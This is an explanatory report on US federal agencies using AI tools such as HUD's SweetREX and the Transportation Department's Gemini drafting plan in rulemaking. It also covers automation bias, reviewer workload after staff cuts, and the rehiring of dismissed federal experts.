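DOGE also promoted SweetREX, a tool for finding regulations to delete, at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Employees received a spreadsheet with the tool's recommendation for each section of the department's regulations. The instructions in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, made deletion "the default case." To accept a deletion, an employee selected "agree." Employees had to write three or four sentences explaining why they wanted to keep a section that the tool recommended deleting, but one sentence was enough to delete a section that it recommended keeping.

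The tool's criteria included whether a regulation was clearly based on the best reading of the law, and whether its costs appeared to outweigh its public benefits. These are difficult legal and economic questions. One HUD employee said the tool had made several errors, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

HUD used SweetREX, an AI tool pitched by DOGE, to make decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks, according to TechSpot. The Daily Beast reported in 2025 that DOGE had used AI to delete more than a thousand regulations, but that probably overstates what happened, because a decision to delete a regulation does not repeal it. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* cites a person familiar with the released documents, who said they do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. HUD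 did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its AI inventory does not list the tool.

DOGE promised in its slides to cut the time spent on rulemaking by at least 90 percent. A former Department of Labor employee told FedScoop that DOGE had badly underestimated how long people take to review comments, which often took weeks even for urgent rules. That mistake suggests that DOGE did not know the work well, although it would make the promised savings look smaller.

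Changing internal guidance is easier than changing a regulation. The VA has used AI to repeal some of its guidance documents, according to records described in Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*.

### A consultant's report in Australia

Governments still need to check reports they buy from consultants. In 2025 an outside academic found false references in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for Australia's employment department, which had already accepted and published it. Deloitte later refunded part of its fee and disclosed that it had used a language model.

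### The steps of a federal rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to change a regulation must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones in the final rule (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). For major rules, agencies also estimate costs and benefits, and a White House office reviews the drafts.

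| Step | Staff who usually do or check the work | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate costs and benefits | Economists, scientists and engineers | DOGE promised "basic" estimates from SweetREX |
| Draft the proposal | Subject specialists and lawyers | Department of Transportation plan to use Gemini |
| Sort public comments | Program staff | Tools that group comments by topic or opinion |
| Respond to comments | Specialists and lawyers | SweetREX summarizes arguments, and lawyers choose among them |
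| Write the final rule | Specialists, lawyers and senior officials | SweetREX drafts it within minutes |
| Defend the rule in court | Government lawyers | Judges may question how the agency used AI in earlier steps |

Sorting comments is the step where agencies' use of AI is best documented. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

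Suppose 50,000 people comment on a rule about train brakes, and one engineer points out that the department tested the brakes only on dry track. An AI tool could correctly count the engineer as an opponent, and the department could still miss the most important comment it received. A better tool might flag the comment as unusual and help a reader find it. Participants in a discussion summarized in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation* favored using AI to sort comments while people judge their substance.

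HUD's instructions also let reviewers recommend faster rulemaking procedures, such as a direct final rule, which is meant for routine changes that few people will oppose. If the tool's output is wrong about the law and the reviewer mistakes a deletion for a routine change, outsiders have less chance to point out the error before the rule takes effect.

By August 2026 former federal officials were warning that courts might overturn rules made with AI. Courts expect an agency to show reasoned decision-making, and Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI center at the University of Florida, says it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This alone should not invalidate a rule, because judges can't observe an official's thinking either and instead examine the reasons and evidence the agency has put forward. A rule would be at greater risk if the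 agency's reasons misdescribed the evidence, or if nobody at the agency had considered those reasons before publication.

### The Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The presenter entered a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that would become law.

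One employee also remembered the presenter calling most of a rule's preamble "word salad." An agency explains its reasons and answers comments in the preamble, so judges are likely to examine that part most closely if someone sues.

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting in January that the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. He wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea, and thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write one.

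Drafting is only part of the delay. The Department of Transportation (2026) published a rule on its own rulemaking procedures on April 27, 2026, more than 11 months after proposing it in May 2025. A 20-minute first draft would not have shortened that period, because the proposal was already written. AI might have saved time on reviewing the comments and writing the final text.

Employees at the demonstration understood that they would be proofreading Gemini's drafts. By then the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking." Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, but "with a lot of skepticism."

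Zerzan called the department the first agency "fully enabled to use AI to draft rules." Two of the administration's technology officials doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing." The department, Zerzan and the lawyer who announced the demonstration did not respond to ProPublica.

An employee said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. It is unclear whether the rule took effect or what mistakes, if any, the draft contained. In July 2026 the department adopted an AI policy that requires more oversight of a tool as the frequency, persistence and impact of its use increase. That principle would justify close checking even if staff used AI for only one aviation safety rule.

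### Why the known cases do not give an error rate

Agencies reveal little about how they use AI. HUD withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI there, citing a legal exemption for internal deliberations, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Rodriguez reported in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (2025) that lawyers had trouble learning why, how and when environmental agencies used AI. It is unclear whether an agency must disclose that it used AI to write a rule, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

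The public therefore knows mainly about errors that outsiders could see or that employees reported. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many documents agencies wrote with AI. If outsiders had found five badly flawed documents, for example, the known failures would be a tenth of 50 documents but only one in a thousand of 5,000. Federal staff have used AI in rulemaking for years, according to Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). Reporters have little reason to write about the AI-assisted summaries that were correct.

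Other errors may never be discovered. A reader can look up a false reference in an hour, but would struggle to notice that a model had left an important study out of an unpublished memo. False references are therefore probably overrepresented among the known errors.

Officials also made serious errors without AI. Most intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's nuclear program in 2002. In the 1990s the National Performance Review claimed billions of dollars in savings that government auditors could not substantiate. The health report's broken links and wrong issue numbers are also ordinary mistakes, and people may have made many of them. A nonexistent paper credited to a real researcher is much harder to explain as a mistake of memory, because someone who misremembers a study usually gets a detail wrong rather than inventing a whole paper.

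In a small test by the British business department, employees who used Copilot summarized reports more accurately than those who worked without it. Auditors could check whether AI makes official documents better or worse overall by counting the serious errors in random samples of similar documents written with and without it.

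## Whether a smaller staff can check AI-drafted analysis

The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs both relied on employees to catch their AI tools' mistakes, which is harder after large staff cuts. An office that uses AI to write more reports with fewer people has less time to check each one, and it may no longer employ the person who would have noticed an error.

### What a reviewer needs

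A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the knowledge, time, access to sources and authority to find an error and have it corrected. Any careful reader can find a wrong sum, but only someone who knows the research on a chemical is likely to notice that a draft leaves out the most important study. Reviewers need time because tracing a claim to its source takes much longer than reading it. They also need to see the sources, including ones the draft does not cite.

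Reviewers have authority if their objections can change the document. An agency can weaken that authority by making it more work to object than to approve, as the Department of Housing and Urban Development did with its tool for deleting regulations.

Strength in one of these areas can't easily make up for weakness in another. Suppose a reviewer has a 90 percent chance of having time to reach a faulty passage, a 90 percent chance of recognizing the problem, a 90 percent chance of confirming it in the sources, and a 90 percent chance of getting it changed:

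Chance of correction = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66 percent

If the chance of reaching the passage in time falls to 45 percent, the result falls to 33 percent. Perfect knowledge, sources and authority would then raise the result to only 45 percent.

Job cuts directly reduce the time and knowledge an office has. They may also weaken its authority, because employees who fear dismissal may object less. AI tools could make sources easier to access by linking each claim to a document.

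### What federal policy requires

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-25-21, is the main policy on how agencies use AI. It was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that the memo took precedence over OPM's own guidance.

M-25-21 reserves its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, among other things, rights, safety or access to services. The rules can cover more than decisions about individuals. An AI-drafted safe dose for a chemical could qualify if the EPA relied on it to set a limit. An AI-drafted memo on trade policy usually would not qualify, even if a cabinet secretary read it before making a decision.

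The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they document otherwise. They include screening job applicants, deciding on benefits and identifying criminal suspects. Translation is on the list if it directly informs an agency decision, but summaries and policy analysis are not.

Several exemptions cover analytic work. The memo does not apply to AI that agencies use to do basic or applied research, or to AI in national security systems. It encourages intelligence agencies to follow its rules for high-impact AI but does not require them to, and they have their own AI ethics principles. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump pressed those agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies.

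Agencies must test high-impact tools before using them, monitor them afterward, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. An employee who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment of its likely effects. But the memo does not specify how much a reviewer should know about a document's subject or how long checking it should take. For other uses, agencies write their own policies on generative AI, and older federal standards for the quality of published information still apply.

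The policy's history helps explain why it barely covers analysis. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both M-25-21 and the Biden administration's version to a decade of advocacy that also produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. A policy with that origin would naturally focus on people a government decision could harm, rather than on whether a secretary gets good advice.

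Agencies also have considerable freedom to decide that a tool is not high-impact. The Biden administration's rules applied to tools that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, a broader test than "a principal basis." Brookings found that agencies rated 445 of their AI uses as high-impact in 2025, or 12.3 percent, down from 16.5 percent in the equivalent categories a year earlier. Of the uses it could match between the two years, 32 lost their higher-risk label, more than half of them because the agency said the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

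It is hard to tell whether agencies follow the rules, even for high-impact tools. More than 85 percent of the high-impact tools in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Descriptions in the public inventory are typically only a sentence long, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026).

OPM's August 2026 guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), comes closer to requiring meaningful review. It encourages agencies to use AI and explains how an official's review can keep a tool out of the high-impact category. When AI summarizes a job application, the official must examine both the summary and the applicant's documents, and must justify the decision using the applicant's documents, not the summary. The summary must identify the documents it relies on, and the agency must check samples for accuracy.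 If officials in practice just approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the guidance generally a positive step in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But he worried that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job without being covered by the safeguards. M-25-21 sets no similar standard for analysis, so an official may have to check an AI summary of a résumé more carefully than an AI summary of the evidence for a new policy.

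### How often people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own checking would have shown it wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that most of it suggests people "are unable to provide reliable oversight." He also argued that relying on it creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and officials less accountable for the harm their algorithms cause. Green wrote before agencies had chatbots, so his evidence does not show how well an expert can check a long AI-written report.

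In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national security setting. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

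Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants of similar age and education from the original study. For rounds in which the AI was wrong and a careful participant could have seen this, they estimated how often people abandoned a correct answer to follow it. The rate was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and AI experience. (The study also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these count rounds in which the AI was right too.)

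The cadets' training may have helped, but the study can't prove it because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but an analyst who hears that the agency has approved a chatbot may trust it on subjects the agency never tested.

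People can also trust a machine too little. The researchers counted both groups as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the rounds. That figure is probably too high, because the number of rounds suggests that they included cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the system's output.

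Automation bias could be either more or less likely in an analyst's work than in the aircraft test. Participants in the test had only seconds to look, while an analyst may have hours. But participants also had a guide to the right answer, which an analyst checking a forecast does not have.

Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a tool is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As AI drafts improve, reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The number of missed errors could still fall if the drafts improve faster than the reviewers' attention declines.

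### Whether using AI weakens the skill to check it

Reviewers may also lose the ability to do the work without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before the centers introduced it with those done without AI afterward.

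In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could have been much smaller or larger.

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results. But the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and it is worrying because the doctors were experienced and had used the AI only briefly.

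Newcomers may respond differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better than conventionally trained ones. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. A more recent Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, describes the evidence on learning and skill loss as scarce.

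The comparable risk for an analytic office is that economists who always start from an AI draft will become worse at deciding what the data mean. They could also learn from good drafts, especially if they make their own judgment first and then compare it with the AI's. An agency could find out whether its economists are getting better or worse by having them write some reports without AI every few months and asking specialists to grade them.

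### How often models guess

The reviewer's task also depends on which model drafted the analysis. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate at 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

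Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 60 percent of the other 30, it gives 18 false answers, while one that guesses on 10 percent gives three. An agency could save its reviewers a lot of work by choosing a model that guesses less.

How often a model guesses on factual questions doesn't show how many errors its draft reports will contain. A model may make fewer factual mistakes when it works from documents the analyst supplies. A model can also get every fact right and still miss the main finding, as Epoch AI's tests of research tasks showed.

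### What happens when reviewers have less time

A simple model shows how staff cuts and extra output can combine. All the numbers are invented. An office has 40 analysts who each work 150 hours a month and spend 20 percent of that time reviewing 60 drafts. They have 1,200 hours for review, or 20 hours per draft. Each draft contains two errors, and the share that reviewers catch depends on h, the number of hours they spend on it:

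Share of errors caught = 1 − e^(−h/10)

Reviewers find the obvious errors first, so they find fewer with each extra hour. They catch 45 percent of the errors in six hours, 63 percent in ten and 86 percent in 20. The original office therefore misses about 16 of its 120 errors a month.

The office then shrinks to 24 analysts and uses AI to produce 120 drafts. The analysts still spend 20 percent of their time on review, which now comes to 720 hours, or six hours per draft. If AI drafts also contain two errors each, the office misses about 132 errors a month.

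| Analysts | Drafts a month | What else changes | Hours per draft | Errors missed a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Nothing (the original office) | 20 | 16 |
| 24 | 60 | Nothing | 12 | 36 |
| 40 | 120 | Nothing | 10 | 88 |
| 24 | 120 | Nothing | 6 | 132 |
| 24 | 120 | One error per draft | 6 | 66 |
| 24 | 120 | Less expert reviewers need 50% more time | 6 | 161 |
| 24 | 120 | Reviewers catch 21% fewer errors | 6 | 154 |
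| 24 | 120 | Review takes 60% of staff time | 18 | 40 |
| 24 | 60 | Review takes a third of staff time | 20 | 16 |

In this example, doubling the number of drafts leads to more missed errors than losing 16 analysts does. It doubles the number of errors to find and halves the time for checking each draft, while the job cuts reduce only the time. The 21 percent loss matches the relative fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, but there is no evidence that analysts' detection rate would fall by the same amount.

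The smaller office would need AI drafts with about 0.25 errors each to miss no more errors in total than the original office. This standard is strict because it ignores the value of having twice as many reports. The office would need drafts with about 0.5 errors each just to keep each published report as accurate as before.

More review time could also close the gap. If AI drafts still had two errors each, the 24 analysts would need to spend 27 hours reviewing each of the 120 drafts, or about 90 percent of their working time. But if they kept output at 60 drafts, they could match the original office by spending a third of their time on review, which seems feasible if AI does much of the writing. The case for a smaller staff is therefore much stronger if managers use the time AI saves to check drafts rather than publish more.

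Extra time helps less if nobody in the office has the knowledge to recognize the errors. If reviewers would miss one error in five however long they looked, they would miss at least 48 errors a month in 120 drafts, three times as many as the original office missed.

The model treats every error as equally serious, but a real office can give more time to the drafts that matter most. The 24 analysts could spend 20 hours on each of the 24 most important drafts and 2.5 hours on each of the others. They would miss more errors in total, about 156, but the number missed in the most important drafts would be six or seven, compared with 26 if every draft got six hours. This works only if someone can tell in advance which drafts matter most, and a routine table can turn out to matter a great deal.

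### Random mistakes and a steady slant

Random errors partly cancel out when estimates are added together. Suppose an agency estimates the cost of 100 similar projects, and each estimate is off by about 10 percent in a random direction. The total will typically be off by about 1 percent. But if an AI tool also makes every estimate 3 percent too low, the total will stay about 3 percent too low no matter how many projects the agency adds. A reviewer who checks one estimate at a time could easily dismiss a 3 percent difference as normal uncertainty.

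The same problem affects judgments without a single right answer. EPA scientists sometimes have to choose between an uncertainty factor of 3 and one of 10 when both are defensible. Suppose experienced staff chose the larger factor in half of these close cases, and an AI tool recommends it in 40 percent of them. Each recommendation would look reasonable, but together they would make the agency's safe doses less strict.

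By the usual statistical standards, the agency would need about 194 close cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At 50 such cases a year, collecting them would take nearly four years. Human analysts have slants too, but their slants vary, while thousands of officials across the government may get advice from a single model.

AI has one advantage here, because an agency can test a model on thousands of invented cases in a day. It could keep the evidence the same and change only the name of a chemical's manufacturer or the party that proposed a policy. If the advice changes, the agency has found a bias. To test whether the model is too cautious or not cautious enough, the agency also needs a standard to compare the advice with, such as decisions its experienced scientists made independently.

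Federal policy addresses part of this problem. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) calls for the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, nonpartisan and open about uncertainty. Vendors seeking contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. These disclosures are useful, but vendors have an interest in reporting little bias. A politically neutral model could also underestimate construction costs or favor the answer that a user's question implies, so agencies still need to test models on their own work.

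### Ways to make checking easier

A second AI model can check a draft before a person does. In the example of 24 analysts and 120 drafts, suppose the second model flags five passages per draft, of which one is a real error and four are false alarms. If reviewers spend half an hour on each flag, they have 3.5 hours left per draft to look for the other error. Despite the false alarms, they would miss about 85 errors a month instead of 132.

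Using a second AI model to check the first model's draft would help less if both tended to make the same mistakes. Using models from different companies may help, but models trained on much of the same text could still repeat the same wrong assumption.

Linking each claim in a draft to a passage in a source could save reviewers even more time. If links halved the time needed to find errors, the 24 analysts would miss about 72 errors a month without a second model. Using both links and a second model would reduce that to about 60. If the office also went back to 60 drafts a month, it would miss only about nine. These assumptions are generous, but they show how a smaller staff could miss fewer errors than the original 40 analysts did.

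A link can also make a weak claim look well supported, as happened with some of the real studies cited in the health commission's corrected report. Readers can't tell from the links what a draft has left out. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best designs encourage people to check an AI's output independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. An office could apply this by having the reviewer read the main sources and write down a conclusion before opening the AI draft.

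An office could tell whether its AI drafts were close to the break-even point by checking a random sample thoroughly. Specialists who spent 20 hours on each of 12 randomly chosen drafts would find about 21 errors if drafts averaged two errors each, but only about three if they averaged 0.25. They would have less time for the other 108 drafts, so the office would miss about ten more errors that month, but the sampling still seems worthwhile.

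Sampling is much worse at finding rare but serious errors. If 2 percent of drafts contained a serious error, a sample of 12 would have only a 22 percent chance of including at least one. An office could pool its samples over several months, or with other offices, but by then some of the flawed reports would have reached their readers.

Auditors who want to know how an error arose also need the AI's original draft and the employee's instructions to it, which may no longer exist. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), using an AI platform does not automatically create a federal record. Even when it does, agencies may destroy some of those records once they are no longer needed or a later version exists. Keeping everything would be costly, but an office could keep the drafts and instructions for the reports it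 samples and for its most important decisions.

Outside experts can supply knowledge that an office has lost, and they don't depend on its managers for promotion. They are more likely to notice a slant if they did the same analysis without the agency's AI tool. Having them review 120 drafts a month would be slow and expensive, and they could not see classified or confidential material without permission. An agency could have them review its most important reports and compare many documents at once each year. Several agencies have shut down advisory committees that could have helped, so those agencies would first have to find new reviewers and give them access to the sources.

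## Rehiring and rebuilding after the cuts

An agency that no longer has enough experts to check its analysis can try to hire some of them back. In February 2025 the government recalled nuclear weapons and bird flu specialists within days of firing them. The Department of Education's research arm waited six months to begin rebuilding.

### Reversals in 2025

Brookings counted 25,747 cases in which the administration fired people and then rehired them. The government keeps no official tally, so Brookings relied on news reports and press releases. It corrected its list in January 2026. Courts appear to have ordered about half of the reversals. In about a quarter, the agency announced the rehiring before a court decision or without one.

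Later data have not settled how many employees were rehired. GAO could not determine how many of the 127,360 people hired in 2025 were returning employees. Subtracting Brookings' figure from the number of departures would be unreliable, because firings reversed within days may never have been recorded as departures.

| Staff | Dismissed | Returned or asked back | Delay | Who reversed the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
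| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | 300–350 | All but 28 returned | 1–5 days | Department of Energy, under pressure from Congress |
| Bird flu staff | Not published | Not published | Days | Department of Agriculture |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), April 2025 | 2,400 | About 780 | 1–3 months | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) |
| CDC, October 2025 | At least 700 | 700 | Two weeks at most | CDC, which called the layoffs errors |
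| Education's Office for Civil Rights | 299 | 247 | 9 months | Department of Education, after court orders |
| Education's research arm | 170 left, mostly through layoffs | At least 7 | 6–14 months | Department of Education |

The Department of Energy fired the NNSA staff on February 13. Michigan Public reported that lawmakers were furious and that pressure grew on Energy Secretary Chris Wright to reverse the decision. The department changed course the next day but had trouble finding the people it wanted back. *FDA and USDA among federal agencies aiming to rehire workers*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes an internal email with the line "we do not have a good way to get in touch" with them. By the following Tuesday, all but 28 of the roughly 300 people fired had returned, according to Good Morning America. Brookings puts the number fired at 350.

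The Department of Agriculture also rescinded its firings of bird flu staff within days. It later halted a plan to lay off a quarter of the staff at 58 facilities that respond to the disease. Republicans in Congress had criticized the plan, and bird flu had driven up the price of eggs, which Trump had often talked about in his campaign.

HHS reinstated about 450 CDC employees in June, having already restored 328 at the agency's workplace safety institute. Together they made up about a third of the 2,400 CDC employees whose jobs HHS had cut in April, according to The Jackpot's *Trump Administration Scrambles to Rehire Key Federal Workers After DOGE Firings*. The April cuts had eliminated the CDC's lead-poisoning team while it was helping Milwaukee deal with lead in its schools. The CDC had to refuse the city's request for specialists, KION reported. The whole team later returned, along with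 its division.

The CDC's October layoffs included people who had worked on the Ebola response. Congress canceled the government's other shutdown layoffs in November 2025, and the administration agreed in September 2026 to rescind the policy behind them (Heckman 2026, *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*).

In March 2025, HHS and the Department of Veterans Affairs invited more than 5,000 dismissed employees to return, but many soon lost their jobs again in a restructuring, according to Health Exec's *CDC rehires over 400 people on infectious disease and environmental health teams*.

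The National Weather Service instead sought new staff, and received permission to hire 125 meteorologists despite the freeze, partly for offices that had stopped staffing the overnight shift, according to AURN's *DOGE Cupid Shuffle*. That figure is the most it was allowed to hire, and the number who started work may differ.

### The education research office

The Institute of Education Sciences funds research, evaluates federal education programs and includes the National Center for Education Statistics. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on December 1, 2026, is the most detailed account of an analytic office trying to recover from the cuts.

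In March 2025 the Department of Education decided that the institute needed 20 of its 192 staff to meet its legal duties. GAO asked for the analysis behind that number, and neither the department nor the institute produced any. The 141 people who received layoff notices included 64 education research analysts and 50 statisticians.

By September 2025 the institute had concluded that it lacked certain skills. Over the next eight months it hired at least nine people, including at least seven it had previously laid off. By September 2026 it had advertised at least 12 more jobs. If it fills those 12, it will have replaced at least 21 of the 170 people who left.

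The department also ended 108 of the institute's contracts without consulting its acting director. In June 2025 it told a court that it had revived or would revive 20 of them to comply with the law, according to Youth Today's *Education Department reinstates some research and data activities* (2025). Returning analysts may therefore find that the studies they managed have ended.

Education Secretary Linda McMahon told Congress in May 2025 that a restructuring sometimes cuts "a little in the muscle," but that "you can bring people back." By then she had rehired 74 of the roughly 2,000 people who had left the department. After GAO published its findings, a department spokesperson called hiring for specialized expertise "a sign of disciplined, agile management," as Blake (2026) reports in *Layoffs Put Education Department's Research Arm "At Risk"*. Rehiring seven people shows that managers noticed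 a mistake, but the institute still had no workforce plan 18 months after the layoffs, which makes the rehiring look less like disciplined management.

### New recruits

Hiring in 2025 went mainly to the administration's priorities. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security hired 92 people for every 100 who left, while the EPA hired 10, the National Science Foundation 7 and the General Services Administration (GSA) 4. GSA shrank by 37 percent, and its buildings service lost more than 2,500 people. Government Executive reported that in August 2026 GSA was looking to "meaningfully increase" hiring.

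Brookings found that agencies posted more than 73,000 jobs on the government's main hiring website between Trump's inauguration and mid-November 2025, but had selected candidates for only about 14,400 of them. Some of the other jobs were presumably still open.

The best-known recruitment drive of 2026 was Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had started in December 2025. About 10 recruits had started work by May 2026 and 60 by June. By November there were about 500, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The chief information officer at the Department of Energy blamed lengthy onboarding for the slow pace. The 500 recruits would replace less than 4 percent of the 13,986 information technology managers the government lost in 2025.

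These recruits may help agencies test AI tools, but few are likely to know much about toxicology or the Chinese military. Other hiring also favors newcomers. In August 2026, OPM set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least a third of outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

The 20,557 new hires that the Partnership for Public Service matched with deferred resignations generally had less experience than the people who left. On average they started 1.4 grades lower on the federal pay scale, and 63 percent had never worked for the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds*. Agencies hired 8,642 of them between February and August 2025, before the experienced employees had formally left. Many of those employees were probably already on paid leave, so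 they could not train the new hires.

OPM replies that people from outside government bring useful experience, and that an organization where 44 percent of employees are over 50 needs to develop younger ones. This is a good argument for hiring junior analysts, though it would be stronger if the government had kept more of the employees who could have trained them.

### Why a recall may not restore an office

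The longer a recall takes, the more people find other work. Of the 299 employees the Department of Education tried to lay off from its civil rights office, 52 had left by November 2025. Those with the best prospects elsewhere probably left first, although the figures do not show this. Agencies can still find some of the others. *Some former federal employees are still struggling to find the right fit* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in October 2026 some former employees were struggling to find jobs that matched their skills.

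A recall works best when it brings back a whole team, as it did with the CDC's lead specialists, who could presumably resume their work with the same colleagues and director. The seven people who returned to the education institute had to work without most of their old colleagues, and some of their former tasks may have depended on what those colleagues knew. Support staff matter too, and the Food and Drug Administration planned to rehire even its travel bookers because its inspectors travel constantly.

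Security clearances can lapse during a long absence, which could delay the return of intelligence analysts who left the government. This was probably not a problem for the NNSA staff, who were away for only days, and it should matter less for the detailees whom Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, is trying to recall.

Trust may take the longest to recover. In August 2026 the CDC's new director, Erica Schwartz, promised staff "no retribution for honest thought and honest conversation," according to Government Executive's *New CDC chief looks to rebuild a workforce fearful of retaliation* (2026). Newsday reported that she also acknowledged that employees felt burned out and that programs Congress had funded lacked staff. Government Executive reported that three months later she said morale was at an "all-time low."

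In the *State of CDC Workforce Report*, 99 percent of respondents said that the changes at the agency had lowered morale. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond, and the job cuts were not the only cause, since Kennedy had also clashed with CDC staff over vaccines. Still, analysts who lost their jobs and were rehired have an obvious reason to be careful about contradicting the people who rehired them.

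The quick recalls are still good evidence that the government could correct some of its mistakes. Officials restored most of the NNSA staff in less than a week, and no nuclear accident followed. A slower, more careful process might have avoided the error, but it might also have left more unnecessary jobs in place.

This kind of correction depends on someone noticing the gap. Members of Congress understood at once why the country needs people to look after its warheads, and officials in Milwaukee knew that the CDC had turned the city down. People outside an analytic office may not notice that it has stopped studying a question, or that its latest report rests on a weak assumption. Its staff could therefore be recalled much later, when more of them will have settled into other jobs.

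### What one reversal cost

The most complete figures come from GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights*. The office enforces civil rights law rather than producing analysis, but the costs of paid leave work the same way in analytic offices.

The department put the 299 employees on paid leave on March 21, 2025. It planned to dismiss them in June, but court orders prevented this. It briefly reinstated 85 people in September and then put them back on leave. In December it recalled the 247 who remained, and in January 2026 it canceled the layoffs.

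The department told the court that the leave cost "nearly $1 million per week." GAO used a range of $750,000 to $1 million:

March 21 to September 5: 24 weeks × $0.75–1 million = $18–24 million

September 8 to December 12: 14 weeks × $0.75–1 million = $10.5–14 million

Total: $28.5–38 million

This comes to between $95,000 and $127,000 for each of the 299 employees. The cost was probably near the top of that range in the early months and should have fallen as people left.

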